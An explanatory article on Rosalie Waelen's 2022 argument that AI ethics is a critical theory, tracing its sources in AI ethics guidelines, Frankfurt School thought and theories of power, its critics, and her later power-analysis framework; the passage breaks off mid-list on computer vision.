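# Rosalie Waelen's "Why AI Ethics Is a Critical Theory": the argument, its later development and its reception

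## Before 2022: AI ethics principles, critical theory and the concept of power

*Why AI Ethics Is a Critical Theory* is an article by the philosopher Rosalie Waelen, published in the journal *Philosophy & Technology* in February 2022, when she was a doctoral candidate at the University of Twente. Waelen argues that the ethical principles that companies, governments and scholars most often propose for artificial intelligence (AI) share one underlying concern, human emancipation and empowerment. She concludes that AI ethics resembles a critical theory, which diagnoses power relations in order to help people overcome domination. She recommends looking for ethical problems by asking how an AI system affects power, instead of checking it against a list of principles.

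### The principled approach

In the second half of the 2010s, companies, ministries, professional bodies and campaign groups began to publish lists of ethical principles for AI. Waelen calls assessing AI by such lists the principled approach. Her account of what the lists contain comes largely from a survey by Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), who collected 84 documents setting out principles or guidelines for AI, 88 per cent of them released after 2016. They coded each document's content, sorted the codes into eleven clusters, and counted how many documents mention each cluster.

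| Cluster | Documents (of 84) | Some of the terms it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 73 | explainability, interpretability, disclosure |
| Justice and fairness | 68 | equality, non-discrimination, access, redress |
| Non-maleficence | 60 | safety, security, prevention of harm |
| Responsibility | 60 | accountability, liability |
| Privacy | 47 | personal or private information |
| Beneficence | 41 | well-being, peace, common good |
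| Freedom and autonomy | 34 | consent, choice, self-determination, empowerment |
| Trust | 28 | trust |
| Sustainability | 14 | environment, energy |
| Dignity | 13 | dignity |
| Solidarity | 6 | social security, cohesion |

These figures are from 2019 and mainly cover richer countries. Issuers in the United States and the United Kingdom account for more than a third of the documents, and African and South American countries appear only through international bodies.

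No principle occurs in all 84 documents. Five occur in more than half, which Jobin and colleagues took as a sign of convergence, though they called it "apparent" because the documents differ on what the principles mean and require. Some documents that call for transparency recommend disclosing the source code, others the uses of data or the limits of the system. Few define responsibility, and the documents differ on whether it belongs to developers, designers, institutions or a whole industry. Most of the documents that mention trust call for more of it, while one warns against trusting AI too much. Some demands also conflict. For example, larger and more varied datasets may reduce bias, but they are hard to reconcile with giving individuals more control over their data.

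A claim that the principles share an aim must hold for all eleven labels and despite these differences. The counts give it little direct support, because "empowerment" is one of several terms coded under freedom and autonomy, a cluster that fewer than half of the documents mention. Waelen answers that the shared concern usually stays implicit, so she has to bring it out by interpretation.

By 2022 the objections to the principled approach were well known. The principles are not binding, and Waelen describes them as a kind of soft law. Critics found them too abstract to tell a developer what to do, and the philosopher Brent Mittelstadt doubted that they could succeed in AI as they had in medicine. Others objected that a list of principles takes too little account of the social and political setting in which people build and use a system, where problems often start. Jobin and colleagues also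 reported the suspicion that companies used ethics guidelines to recast a social problem as a technical one, or to avoid regulation. At least in Europe, the reliance on soft law has since changed. Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission has been able since 2 August 2026 to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers, as The Next Web reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (August 2026).

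### Critical theory

The term "critical theory" has a narrow and a broad sense. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Critical Theory (Frankfurt School)* (2023), which replaced the older entry that Waelen cites, Robin Celikates and Jeffrey Flynn use the narrow sense to refer to the Frankfurt School, several generations of philosophers and social theorists in the Marxist tradition. The broad sense includes theories that developed alongside emancipatory movements, such as feminist theory, critical race theory and postcolonial theory. Waelen borrows mostly from the Frankfurt School, but her conclusion that AI ethics is a critical theory requires the broad sense, because AI ethics includes company guidelines that don't belong to that school.

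The practical ambition goes back to Karl Marx, who wrote in his eleventh thesis on Feuerbach (1845) that philosophers had only interpreted the world and that the point was to change it. Max Horkheimer turned this ambition into a research programme. In his 1931 inaugural lecture as director of the Institute for Social Research in Frankfurt, he proposed combining philosophy with psychology, political economy and the study of culture. One example of such work is *The Authoritarian Personality* (1950), for which Theodor Adorno and a team of psychologists at Berkeley used a questionnaire scale to identify the traits that might make a person receptive to fascism.

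Horkheimer distinguished critical theory from ordinary social science in a 1937 essay. Traditional theorists take the existing order as given and describe it, which in his view helps to keep it in place, whatever their intentions. Critical theorists ask which forces of domination are at work in a society, reflect on how these forces have shaped their own concepts, and try to produce knowledge that people can use against those forces. Horkheimer called the goal "emancipation from slavery", by which he meant the end of all forms of domination.

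This raises the question of where the critic's standards come from. An external critic brings them from outside, for instance from a theory of justice, while an internal critic holds people to standards they already accept. Most Frankfurt School theorists look for a third way, immanent critique, which Waelen calls immanent transcendence. An immanent critic starts from the often unspoken norms and possibilities in a practice, and from its contradictions, and uses them to argue for a change that the practice cannot accommodate in its current form. If a firm promises promotion on merit but keeps promoting the same sort of person, an internal critic would ask it to keep its promise. An immanent critic would also ask how the firm's work and its idea of merit make the promise fail year after year, and whether both would have to change for the firm to keep it.

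The generations of the school differ over what stands in the way of emancipation:

- Horkheimer and Adorno, in *Dialectic of Enlightenment* (1947), blamed a form of reason that had shrunk to calculating means to ends.
- Jürgen Habermas looked for a remedy in communication, and criticised the way markets and bureaucracies push into areas of life that depend on mutual understanding.
- Axel Honneth turned to recognition, and to the struggles that begin when people experience its denial.
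- Rainer Forst, whom Waelen places in the fourth generation, holds that every person has a right to demand reasons for the arrangements that affect them.

From Forst she takes her two central terms. Emancipation means overcoming social domination; empowerment means widening what individuals or groups are able to do.

Waelen's working definition of critical theory omits some of the aims that critical theorists set themselves. She takes a critical theory to study power structures and relations, aim at emancipation, and seek to change society as well as diagnose it. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Celikates and Flynn list four aspirations for critical theory: to be emancipatory, interdisciplinary, materialist (grounded in social reality) and self-reflexive, meaning that theorists account for the social conditions of their own thinking. It is much easier to find an emancipatory purpose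 in AI ethics than to find guidelines whose authors examine their own position, and a fifth of the documents in the 2019 survey came from private companies. How far AI ethics counts as a critical theory therefore depends a good deal on the definition.

### Four views of power

A theory of domination needs a concept of power, and scholars disagree about almost every feature of power, including whether structures or only agents can hold it, whether its exercise has to be intentional, and whether it requires a conflict of interests. Citing Amy Allen, Mark Haugaard and Faridun Sattarov, Waelen distinguishes four views of power, which she groups under the headings "power-to" and "power-over".

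On the dispositional view, power is the capacity to bring about significant outcomes. Someone who can drive has the power to get a neighbour to hospital at night, even if no neighbour ever falls ill. This capacity is called power-to, and people gain it through empowerment. In Waelen's account, the view's main defender is Peter Morriss, who identified two common mistakes. The exercise fallacy equates power with its use, although a capacity may never be used. The vehicle fallacy equates power with the resources that give rise to it. By this reasoning, a face recognition system is not itself power, though it may give a police force power it did not have before.

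The episodic view concerns what happens when one party exercises power over another, by force, coercion, manipulation or authority. The best-known formula comes from the political scientist Robert Dahl, in *The Concept of Power* (1957): A has power over B in so far as A can make B do what B would not have done anyway. His everyday case is traffic. A man who stands on a corner and "commands" drivers to keep to the right, as they were doing already, has no power over them, whereas a policeman who turns them off their route does. Dahl also gave the idea a measure. Let w be something that A does and x a response by B. The amount of A's power is then

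M = P(x, given w) − P(x, given not-w).

Suppose a student has a 1 in 100 chance of reading a book over the holidays, and a 99 in 100 chance if the teacher threatens to fail him for not reading it. The teacher's power over the student's reading, M, is 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98. If the threat does not change the probability, M is zero and there is no power relation.

M does not depend on what A intends, so it is easier to apply to the side effects of a technology. But Dahl confined power to relations among people, and he distinguished the actor from the base of the actor's power, the resources that are inert until someone uses them. On this account, the company that runs a recommendation algorithm may have a great deal of power, with the algorithm as part of its base, but the algorithm itself has no power over anyone. Dahl's formula therefore applies to "the power of AI" only if the phrase is restated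 in terms like these, as power that people or organizations hold through AI.

Steven Lukes's 1974 definition of power was close to Dahl's. He wrote that A exercises power over B when A affects B in a way that goes against B's interests. In the second edition of his book, in 2005, he conceded that this definition had confused power with its exercise, that power is a capacity, and that one can be powerful by serving the interests of others. Waelen classifies his view as episodic, which fits the 1974 definition better than his most influential idea. Lukes held that power is most effective when it shapes what people perceive and want, so that they accept their position and have no grievance to voice. This idea is close to Waelen's fourth view.

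On the systemic view, institutions, laws, norms and group identities have power over people. For example, someone with no fixed address may be unable to open a bank account and so lose a job that pays by bank transfer. This can happen without anyone wishing the person ill, since the clerk, the bank and the employer may each be following a rule. Waelen values this view because it helps explain the other two views, by showing why some people have capacities and can use them on others, while others are regularly subjected to their use.

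The constitutive view, which Waelen associates above all with Michel Foucault, is that power forms the people subject to it. After ten years of marks and rankings, for example, a pupil may revise without prompting, feel ashamed of a low grade, and think of herself as bad at mathematics. The school has limited her options, but it has also helped to shape her habits and her idea of who she is. Foucault did not belong to the Frankfurt School, and Habermas attacked him for leaving critique without a rational standard, so Waelen's concepts extend beyond the tradition she appeals to.

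She sees no need to choose among the four, a position she bases on Haugaard's work. Lukes had called power an essentially contested concept, meaning that people will always dispute its correct definition because the word carries a value judgement. In *Power* (2010), Haugaard thought this was a step in the right direction but stopped short of a plural view. He proposed treating power as a family resemblance concept, Ludwig Wittgenstein's term for a word such as "game", whose uses overlap although no single feature is common to them all. A concept of power belongs to the family if it is useful. In *The four dimensions of power* (2020), Haugaard compares concepts to tools and thinks that asking for the best definition of power is like asking for the best of all carpenter's tools. He gives the example of the British Admiralty, which replaced "larboard" with "port" in 1867 because the old word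 sounded too much like "starboard" in a gale. Dahl had expected research to yield "a variety of theories of limited scope", so the pluralist position is less of a break with him than it may look.

Pluralism protects Waelen from the objection that she has picked the wrong definition, but it brings two difficulties that Haugaard himself points out. He warns that the family-wide concept is too wide and vague to explain much, so explanations have to rely on the particular concepts within the family. He also argues in *The four dimensions of power* that domination and empowerment are usually mixed. An exploited worker may put up with the job because it brings a wage and a place in a group, which are both forms of empowerment. Waelen links emancipation chiefly with power-over and empowerment chiefly with power-to. If Haugaard is right, the same relation will often belong under both headings.

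### Critical theory and technology before Waelen

Others had applied critical theory to technology before Waelen, and she does not claim to be the first. Andrew Feenberg had been developing a critical theory of technology since 1991. In 2014, Bernd Stahl and colleagues proposed critical theory as an approach to the ethics of information security. In 2016, Christian Fuchs drew on Adorno, Habermas, Honneth and others for a critical theory of communication on the internet.

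According to Delanty and Harris (2021), in *Critical theory and the question of technology*, the first generation of the Frankfurt School wrote about technology at length, mostly as an instrument of domination, but their successors largely ignored it. Habermas did address it in a 1968 essay, but he regarded technology as the technical control of nature, more or less neutral as long as it stayed within its own domain. Delanty and Harris think the rise of social media has made this view outdated. They do not want to revive the older theory either, since its model was the industrial machine. Even a washing machine is more ambiguous than that theory allows, since it frees people, historically mostly women, from tedious work but is also a mass product of industrial capitalism. They propose approaching present-day technology through the school's general concepts. Waelen takes a similar approach.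 She sees little value in applying the early Frankfurt accounts of technology directly to AI, but she keeps the school's concern with power and emancipation.

The work closest to Waelen's in subject is a 2021 article in *AI & Society*, which she does not cite. It applies two of Feenberg's ideas to AI ethics. The first, underdetermination, is that technical requirements leave several workable designs open, and social interests help to decide between them. The second, the technical code, is the background of values and assumptions that makes one of those designs look like the rational choice. The article uses both ideas to explain why principles stall in practice. A lender, for example, may owe its customers both privacy, which favours holding less data, and a careful assessment of risk, which favours holding more. Fairness alone has several mathematical definitions that a system often cannot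 satisfy together. Engineers cannot settle such conflicts on technical grounds, so the article draws attention to the boards and managers who set an organisation's priorities. It uses critical theory to help put principles into practice and leaves open what kind of theory AI ethics itself might be.

Waelen mentions earlier work on AI and power, including Shoshana Zuboff on surveillance capitalism and Safiya Noble on search engines, and remarks that each such discussion deals with a single issue, a single technology or a specific conception of power. She presents two things as new. The first is understanding the field of AI ethics as a critical theory. This is the bolder claim, because it covers AI ethics as people were already practising it, including guideline writers who had never thought of themselves as critical theorists. The second is using that lens for ethical analyses of AI systems,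 with a pluralist concept of power to bring the separate issues together. This is a smaller step, because Sattarov, one of her sources for the four views, had already published a book on technology, power and ethics in 2019.

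## February 2022: reading the principles as concerns about power

Waelen's argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A critical theory aims to change society as well as diagnose it, and its goal is human emancipation.
2. AI ethics aims to change the effects of AI on people and society as well as diagnose them.
3. The principles and debates that dominate AI ethics are fundamentally about emancipation or empowerment.
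4. So AI ethics resembles a critical theory.

She spends little time on the second premise and most of the article defending the third, by redescribing the principles in terms of power. In her account, AI can have power over people without seeking it, because people can use it as an instrument or delegate, and because a system can create or worsen power relations without anyone intending it.

A year later she revised the article as chapter 3 of her dissertation, *The Power of Computer Vision* (2023). Her readings of the principles are nearly the same in both versions, but she changed several of the claims around them.

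### The principles one by one

| Principle | Kind of power | Waelen's reason | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Dispositional | People can know what happens to their data and how a system reaches decisions about them | Empowerment |
| Privacy | Dispositional | People can control their information and decide who has access to it | Empowerment |
| Justice, fairness, solidarity | Mainly systemic, sometimes episodic | Power relations should give everyone equal room to develop | Emancipation |
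| Non-maleficence, beneficence | Relational, partly systemic | People cannot avoid AI, so its power over them should do no harm and preferably some good | Emancipation |
| Responsibility | Relational | Someone must answer for harm, to prevent abuse of the power that AI creates or supports | Emancipation |
| Trust | Relational | People subject to power should not have to worry about its misuse | Emancipation |
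| Freedom and autonomy | Dispositional, episodic and systemic | Autonomy is the ability to rule oneself; negative freedom is the absence of other people's power | Both |

Waelen argues, for example, that calls for transparency are really about empowering individuals. She calls a system transparent if the people it affects can obtain and understand the answers to certain questions, such as what happens to their data and how the system reached a decision about them. People with those answers have "epistemic agency", meaning that they know how the system affects them and can better control their information and those effects. This knowledge and control are capacities, which the dispositional view counts as forms of power, so gaining them is empowerment.

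Suppose an automated system rejects a woman's loan application. If the bank tells her only the result, she can do little except try another bank. If it tells her that a phone bill recorded as unpaid lowered her score, and she had paid it, she can have the record corrected and apply again. The explanation gives her a power, whether or not she uses it. But if the bank tells her that her postcode lowered her score, and allows no appeal, she knows more but has no more control. To turn knowledge into control, she needs something else, such as a right to challenge the decision, which the 2019 survey counts under justice.

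Jobin and colleagues also found that the guidelines present transparency mainly as a way to minimise harm and improve AI, and sometimes as a way to meet legal requirements or build trust. Only a few connect it with participation and democracy. Waelen mentions most of these reasons and offers empowerment as "a different way of explaining" the value of transparency. But if preventing harm is the main reason for transparency, then by her own scheme it belongs with the principles that protect people from power. Who receives the information also matters. Data protection offices and non-profit organisations mainly propose audits, which inform the auditor, who may then act for people who never learn anything about the system.

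Privacy fits more easily. The usual definitions, control over information and restricted access to the self, already describe a capacity.

Justice fits well too, at least in the cases Waelen chooses. She mentions countries that cannot afford AI, and systems that keep misidentifying members of some groups as threats because those groups were missing from the training data. Solidarity means sharing the gains from AI with people who lose their jobs to it. Companies' work on fairness can be much narrower. Mühlhoff (2025) argues that work on bias and fairness ends up as bug-fixing for the industry unless it confronts the economic interests behind AI. For example, a company could make its face recognition fairer by making it equally accurate for every group, then give police more power over everyone by selling them the system to watch all of those groups more closely.

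Waelen concedes in 2022 that non-maleficence and beneficence are "perhaps less strongly related" to power than the other principles. The dissertation drops this concession without adding an argument, although the concession was reasonable. Bodily harm is among the harms that the guidelines mention most, and a delivery robot can break a pedestrian's ankle without dominating anyone. The guidelines' ideas of benefit include prosperity and happiness, and one document extends the benefits to "all sentient creatures". Only a few guidelines bring in power directly, for example by asking developers to minimise its concentration.

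Waelen describes trust as a relation in which A can hold power over B without B having to worry that A will take advantage. This fits demands that developers be trustworthy, but not the demands, common in the private sector, that the public trust AI more. The reason given for more trust in one of the surveyed documents is that AI cannot otherwise fulfil its "world changing potential". That is a reason for people to accept AI's power over them, but it does not protect them from that power.

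The principle of freedom and autonomy supports Waelen's reading most directly. The guidelines call for freedom from manipulation, surveillance and technological experiments, and some use the word "empowerment".

### Machine ethics, moral status and the singularity

Guidelines leave out several debates that philosophers usually count as AI ethics. In machine ethics, philosophers ask which norms an AI system should follow. Others ask whether AI systems could have moral status, or whether a technological singularity, in which machine intelligence outgrows human control, would threaten humanity's survival. Waelen finds that all these debates share a concern about how people should relate to AI and keep control of it, given how powerful it may become.

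This is plausible for the singularity and for much of machine ethics, but less so for moral status. Whether an AI system can suffer is a question about the system's interests, and if it can, the system itself might need emancipation. Waelen discusses only what the debate means for humans.

The dissertation defines AI ethics more narrowly, as the study of the normative issues that AI applications raise. It assigns the rules for autonomous systems to machine ethics and the responsibilities of developers to engineering ethics. The thesis therefore no longer depends on the hardest cases, though the chapter keeps a paragraph on them. But the evidence for the thesis still comes from guidelines, and much of their content looks like engineering ethics under the new definition. They consist largely of instructions to the people who build and deploy AI, and more than a quarter of the 84 documents in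 the survey address the issuer's own members, staff or similar groups.

### South Korea, China and Japan

Critics had objected that the guidelines represent only Western values. Waelen grants that an AI ethics based on Daoism, Confucianism or Ubuntu, a southern African philosophy centred on community, might pay less or no attention to individual emancipation. But she replies that East Asian guidelines resemble the ones in the survey. She cites Gal's *Perspectives and Approaches in AI Ethics* (2019), which was published as a handbook chapter in 2020.

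The South Korean government's 2018 framework has four principles: publicness, accountability, controllability and transparency. Gal describes the Korean approach as a clear hierarchy of humans over machines. Chinese guidelines likewise treat AI as a tool for human benefit. Among Chinese technology companies, Baidu includes equal access and freedom in its principles, and Tencent calls for AI that is reliable and controllable. Waelen treats Japan as a partial exception because the Japanese vision has humans coexisting and evolving with AI and robots. The exception may be smaller than she suggests, because Gal reports that Japan's official principles are also moving towards treating AI as a tool, while Japanese society seeks out machines as partners.

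Ranking humans above machines is not the same as emancipation, however, because a government can keep every machine under strict human control and still use it to dominate citizens. Some of Gal's own material supports this point. Heath's (2020) summary of the chapter mentions a national Chinese textbook on engineering ethics that puts responsibility before freedom and the group before the individual. A Korean research institute's code requires AI to follow the person with the highest priority when several people are involved, which could reinforce existing power structures. The research institute MERICS interprets China's 2019 governance principles as placing collective well-being, as the Communist Party defines it, above individual freedoms. *The Development of AI Ethics in Japan* draws on official documents from 2014 to 2023 and interviews with three members of the committees that drafted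 the principles. It describes a deeply conservative approach that helps to reproduce inequality and discrimination, despite the progressive values in the texts.

In the dissertation, Waelen drops the comparison of the three countries. She argues instead that emancipation can be a goal for groups as well as individuals, so her thesis can accommodate approaches that focus on the common good. This works for a people seeking independence from a colonial power, but not for a guideline that individuals should give way to the group. The new answer also shows only that the concept of emancipation could cover non-Western approaches, whereas in 2022 she at least tried to show what their authors want.

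### Is power what the principles have in common?

The objections in this part and the next are an independent assessment of the argument. Any published work that supports a point is named alongside it.

Each of Waelen's readings shows at most that a principle can be described in terms of power, but the third premise is that the principles are fundamentally about emancipation or empowerment. Other concepts, such as human rights and well-being, can unify the list about as well. The legal scholar Sartor regards human rights and social values as central to both the ethics and the law of AI. Privacy and non-discrimination are already rights, and the survey found that guidelines tie dignity closely to human rights. Well-being directly covers non-maleficence and beneficence, including the broken ankle, and transparency then becomes a means of avoiding harm, which is how the guidelines usually present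 it.

Ratti (2025), in *Three Kinds of AI Ethics*, discusses another possible foundation for the principles. Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, who formulated the four standard principles of medical ethics, trace them to a "common morality" that applies to all persons everywhere. If developing AI is a kind of human conduct, common morality applies to it too, and the principles have a shared source without any appeal to power. Ratti thinks that explainability is the only principle that seems specific to AI, and that it can be reduced to others, such as justice and respect for autonomy. Waelen reduces explainability to dispositional power instead, and nothing in the guidelines seems to show which reduction is correct.

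Ratti also uses the capability approach of Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum, who judge policies by what people are actually free to do and be. His example is a 2019 United Nations roadmap that assesses AI against existing development goals and human rights. Capabilities are close to what Waelen calls dispositional power, so someone who preferred this approach could keep most of what she writes about transparency and privacy, but would need to add an account of who has power over whom.

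Waelen does not compare power with any of these alternatives. She could reply that power underlies them, since people need rights to protect them from domination by others. A defender of well-being would answer that domination is bad because it makes people's lives worse. Waelen could also appeal to Haugaard's criterion of usefulness and argue that power is one useful way of reading the principles. That may be enough for her practical proposal, but it is a weaker claim than the third premise.

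The 2022 article also gives no reading of sustainability or dignity. Their low frequency cannot explain the omission, because solidarity appears in fewer documents and does get a reading. Waelen's dissertation discusses sustainability but still leaves out dignity, which would be easy to add because some guidelines take it to rule out automated classification and the forced acceptance of AI. She considers the link to emancipation obvious for socio-economic sustainability. Environmental sustainability can be included if its purpose is to protect living conditions for future humans, but not if ecosystems matter for their own sake. She admits that the principle fits less easily and adequately than the others. She also writes that, on the human-centred view, it could be defined in terms of "emancipation or well-being", and so concedes that well-being, a rival concept, would serve equally well.

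Waelen does not use constitutive power, one of her four kinds, in these readings. It would have fit naturally with manipulation, since a recommendation system can change what teenagers want to look like as well as what they watch, but she mentions manipulation only as something to be free from. The omission does not refute her thesis, because the other three kinds are enough for the readings she gives. It may mean that guideline writers have paid little attention to how AI shapes people.

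In a footnote, Waelen lists work on power by other scholars, including John Danaher on rule by algorithm and Paul de Laat on the disciplinary power of predictive algorithms, and remarks that the dominant guidelines do not address these issues. This seems to conflict with Waelen's view that the guidelines are fundamentally about power, unless that view concerns their aims and the remark concerns their coverage. A building code that omits asbestos is still meant to keep people safe. But Waelen defines a critical theory as one that studies power structures and relations, so guidelines that overlook those structures share its aim at most. *AI Ethics Needs Good Data* (2021) is harsher, arguing that the language of AI ethics is depoliticised and that attention should move to power and privilege. Asaro (2023), in *Politicizing Data*, sees weaknesses in any attempt to examine power from an ethical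 perspective, and in basing social policy on individual responsibility.

### Does AI ethics meet the definition?

The second premise is true of many scholars and campaigners, but doubtful for some others who write guidelines. Van Maanen (2022) notes in *AI Ethics, Ethics Washing, and the Need to Politicize Data Ethics* that many technology companies publish guidelines to "wash away" concerns about their policies. Such a company wants to change what people think of it, and may want its products to stay as they are. Waelen could exclude these guidelines as insincere, but she would need a way to identify them. Companies also issued a good share of the texts from which she derives the field's shared aim.

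Even if all the premises are true, the test may be too easy to pass. Medical ethics is meant to change what doctors do. Informed consent gives patients a power they would otherwise lack, and the duty to do no harm protects them during treatment. Human rights law is meant to change how states behave and to protect people from state power. Both seem to qualify as critical theories by the same two criteria. Waelen could accept this, since she already uses the term in its broad sense. But she also describes AI ethics as unlike other fields in applied ethics, and a label that fits medical ethics equally well does not support that claim.

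James Bohman sets a stricter test in *Critical Theory*, the older Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry that Waelen cites. He requires a critical theory to be explanatory, practical and normative at the same time, while Waelen's two marks cover only the practical and the normative. Some guidelines ask for attention to the processes that lead to harm, but a principle such as "avoid unfair bias" does not explain why biased systems keep appearing.

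Another possible test is the role of the people affected. Horkheimer wanted the theorist to form "a dynamic unity with the oppressed class" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). *Ethical Frameworks and Computer Security Trolley Problems* (2023) uses the term "emancipatory ethics" for approaches centred on the self-emancipation of oppressed or marginalised people, who should be able to contest power asymmetries and perhaps lead in deciding what is right. Under most of the principles in Waelen's table, someone else protects people from power. The exceptions in the survey are calls for a right to challenge decisions and for including civil society and the people affected.

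In 2022 Waelen treated immanent critique as the way critical theorists pursue their practical goal, but her 2023 dissertation makes it a separate, third characteristic of critical theory. Yet the chapter's conclusion compares AI ethics with critical theory only on the other two, the emancipatory aim and the practical goal. AI ethics would probably not fit the third as well. Ratti places the principled approach in a kind of AI ethics that measures systems against normative commitments that already exist outside them. If society at large accepts those commitments, this is internal critique. An immanent critic would also ask what in the way companies develop and sell AI keeps them from meeting those commitments.

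The dissertation also simplifies the aim. The article uses the phrase "emancipation and empowerment" throughout, but the revised thesis statement mentions only emancipation, which Waelen now explains as freedom from the forms of power that keep people from ruling their own lives. Transparency and privacy are still treated as forms of empowerment, so they now support the thesis only if being able to do more also makes people freer in this sense. The case of the woman who learned about her postcode shows that it does not always do so.

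Waelen words the conclusion differently across the article, using "is" in the title, "resembles" in the abstract and "just like" in the final section. In a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, *Why AI ethics is a critical theory*, Waelen (2022) writes that "we can call" AI ethics a critical theory because of its implicit concern with power. The dissertation keeps "is" in the chapter title but has "resembles" in the italicised conclusion. The weaker word, "resembles", suits the argument better. Two shared features can establish a resemblance, but they show that AI ethics is a critical theory only if a critical theory needs no other features, and by 2023 Waelen required a third.

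## From reading to method, 2022 to 2023: power analysis in place of a checklist

In 2022 Waelen expected five benefits from analysing AI systems in terms of power. Words like "empowerment" would give ethicists a common language with developers, data scientists, policymakers and lawyers. They would also make targets clearer, since "give people more control over their data" is more specific guidance for a developer than "respect privacy". Someone asking about power may notice problems missing from any list, especially those rooted in a system's social setting. The analyst could also borrow from critical theory, such as its work on capitalism or recognition. Finally, the analysis would show that the principles share a common aim.

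Waelen later narrowed the first two claims. In *The Power of Computer Vision*, her 2023 dissertation, she recommends the approach for interdisciplinary work "at least within the humanities and social sciences", which leaves out the developers and data scientists. She also concedes that the approach will be hard to turn into legislation and that principles may be more useful for writing policy guidelines. These concessions are significant because a main complaint against the principles was that people could not act on them.

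### Mittelstadt's comparison with medicine

Waelen offers the common aim as an answer to Mittelstadt (2019). In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, Mittelstadt compares AI development with medicine, where ethical principles have had real influence, and finds four differences.

The first concerns aims and duties. Doctors all aim to promote the patient's health, and the law and their professional codes oblige them to act in the patient's interests. AI development has no equivalent of the patient. Developers, users and the people affected often want different things, and a private company's main duty is to its shareholders.

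Second, medicine has a long professional history. Doctors and lawmakers rewrote its rules after terrible failures. The Nuremberg Code of 1947, for example, followed the Nazi experiments on human beings. AI developers come from many disciplines and have no comparable tradition that defines what a good developer does.

Third, medicine has tested ways of turning principles into daily practice, such as ethics committees and licensing boards. In AI, each step from "fairness" to a design requirement needs a new value judgement, and agreement on the principle does not justify those judgements.

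The last difference is accountability. A negligent doctor can be sued or lose the licence to practise, but a software engineer can usually work without a licence, so expulsion from a professional body changes little. Mittelstadt cites a study in which the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, a large professional body, had little effect on the decisions of software engineers and students. He also cites a meta-analysis that found codes affect behaviour only when organisations enforce them and make them part of the organisation's culture.

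Waelen reads the first difference as a complaint that the principles lack a common aim, and she repeats this in her dissertation. But the aim Mittelstadt finds missing is one that developers would share with the people their systems affect. He also accepts that the AI principles closely resemble the four classic principles of medical ethics, so a lack of unity among them can hardly be his concern.

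Suppose an insurer buys software that flags suspicious claims. The developer wants the sale, the insurer wants to pay out less, and the claimant wants her money. All three could agree that AI should serve human emancipation and still disagree about how many honest claims the software may delay. The principles' shared aim doesn't oblige any of the three parties to put the claimant first.

Emancipation could still be useful as an aim. A profession needs an account of its purpose, and emancipation might provide one for AI development, as health does for medicine. But it would need institutions to support it. Mittelstadt suggests licensing the developers of high-risk systems and extending ethical scrutiny from individual professionals to companies and their business models. The European Commission's new power to fine providers of general-purpose models supplies some of the enforcement that was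 missing in 2019. Waelen's concepts are better suited to describing Mittelstadt's problem than to solving it. If the people who build a system owe nothing to those it affects, her concept of systemic power can describe that situation.

### The power framework

In chapter 4 of the dissertation, also published in the *Handbook of Critical Studies of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Waelen turns the 2022 proposal into a two-step framework. The analyst first asks one question about each kind of power, then asks how each finding affects people's autonomy.

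| Kind of power | Question in the first step | Waelen's example | Effect on autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dispositional | How does the application disempower individuals or groups? | A voice assistant filters information for its user | The user may lose the skill of forming a judgement |
| Episodic | How can people use it for force, coercion, manipulation, persuasion or authority? | Personalised advertising leads someone to buy things they can't afford | The buyer's judgement and long-term plans suffer |
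| Systemic | How does it tie into systemic relations of power in society? | An algorithm inherits the prejudices in its training data | Some groups get fewer opportunities and may think less of themselves |
| Constitutive | How can it shape behaviour, thoughts and identity? | A face recognition system labels people in ways that clash with how they see themselves | They lose some control over their life story |

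The second step is needed because power is part of all social life and often harmless. Parents have power over their children, and a woman who persuades her brother to see a doctor exercises episodic power over him. In Waelen's view, power becomes a moral problem when it hinders someone's autonomy.

Waelen's account of autonomy has two parts. Self-legislation is the ability to form and follow one's own judgement. The idea goes back to Immanuel Kant, who held that a moral person obeys a law that comes from within. Self-development is the ability to form and own one's life story. Here Waelen follows the philosopher Seyla Benhabib, whose account does not assume that everyone has a true self to discover. Like feminist philosophers, Waelen adds that people develop both abilities in relation to others.

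The two parts can conflict. Someone who decides, after careful thought, to let an app manage all her money is following her own judgement, but she may then get little practice in making financial decisions. Waelen gives no rule for cases like this.

Waelen says that one can accept the framework without accepting that AI ethics resembles a critical theory. This protects the framework from most of the objections to the 2022 thesis, but it also removes a reason for choosing autonomy as the only standard. If the field is not fundamentally about emancipation, a critic can ask why the second step leaves out pain, illness or damage to nature, except where they limit someone's autonomy.

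Waelen also presents the framework as a form of immanent critique, because the analyst finds problems within a particular use of AI rather than starting from a list. This is only partly right, because the four questions and the standard of autonomy are fixed in advance.

### A smart doorbell

One of Waelen's examples is a doorbell camera that also films part of the street. She discusses it mainly under episodic power, but all four questions apply.

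The woman next door can no longer decide who knows about her visitors, which is a loss of dispositional power. The doorbell's owner can see when she comes home and with whom, while she learns nothing comparable about him. He would exercise episodic power if he used this against her, for instance by telling her landlord that someone seems to have moved in. The manufacturer may collect images from thousands of streets whose residents never agreed to its terms, which adds to its systemic power. The woman's teenage son, who knows that the camera covers the gate, may stop bringing his boyfriend home. If he grows used to hiding that part of his life, the camera has had a constitutive effect.

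In the second step, the analyst would find that the neighbour has lost some control over her own story and that her son has less room to work out who he is.

Someone using a checklist of principles would find some of these issues. Privacy covers the filming of the street, and transparency might lead to a sign by the door. For fairness, they would test whether the doorbell recognises dark-skinned visitors as reliably as others. Some guidelines also mention freedom from surveillance, so a careful reader might think of the son too. But nothing on the list would lead them to consider the relationship between the neighbours, which Waelen's second question raises immediately. The checklist has its own advantage, because someone applying the principle of safety would ask whether the battery can catch fire.

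Neither method settles whether the household may keep the doorbell. The owner may have bought it after a burglary and now feel freer to leave the house, so his autonomy counts too. Waelen says the effect of a power relation on autonomy must be proportionate, but she doesn't explain how to weigh one person's autonomy against another's.

### The trial on computer vision

Waelen tried out the framework on computer vision, the branch of AI that automates the analysis of images and video. The results form chapter 5 of *The Power of Computer Vision* and an article in the journal *AI and Ethics* (2023). Her method was conceptual, based on existing literature and possible uses of the technology rather than empirical case studies. She looked mainly at systems that analyse people, and only at harmful effects.

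Under dispositional power she identifies six ways in which computer vision could disempower people:

- They lose control over information about themselves, because they cannot easily hide their face or their walk from a camera.
- They lose anonymity, for example when they attend a protest or visit a gay bar.
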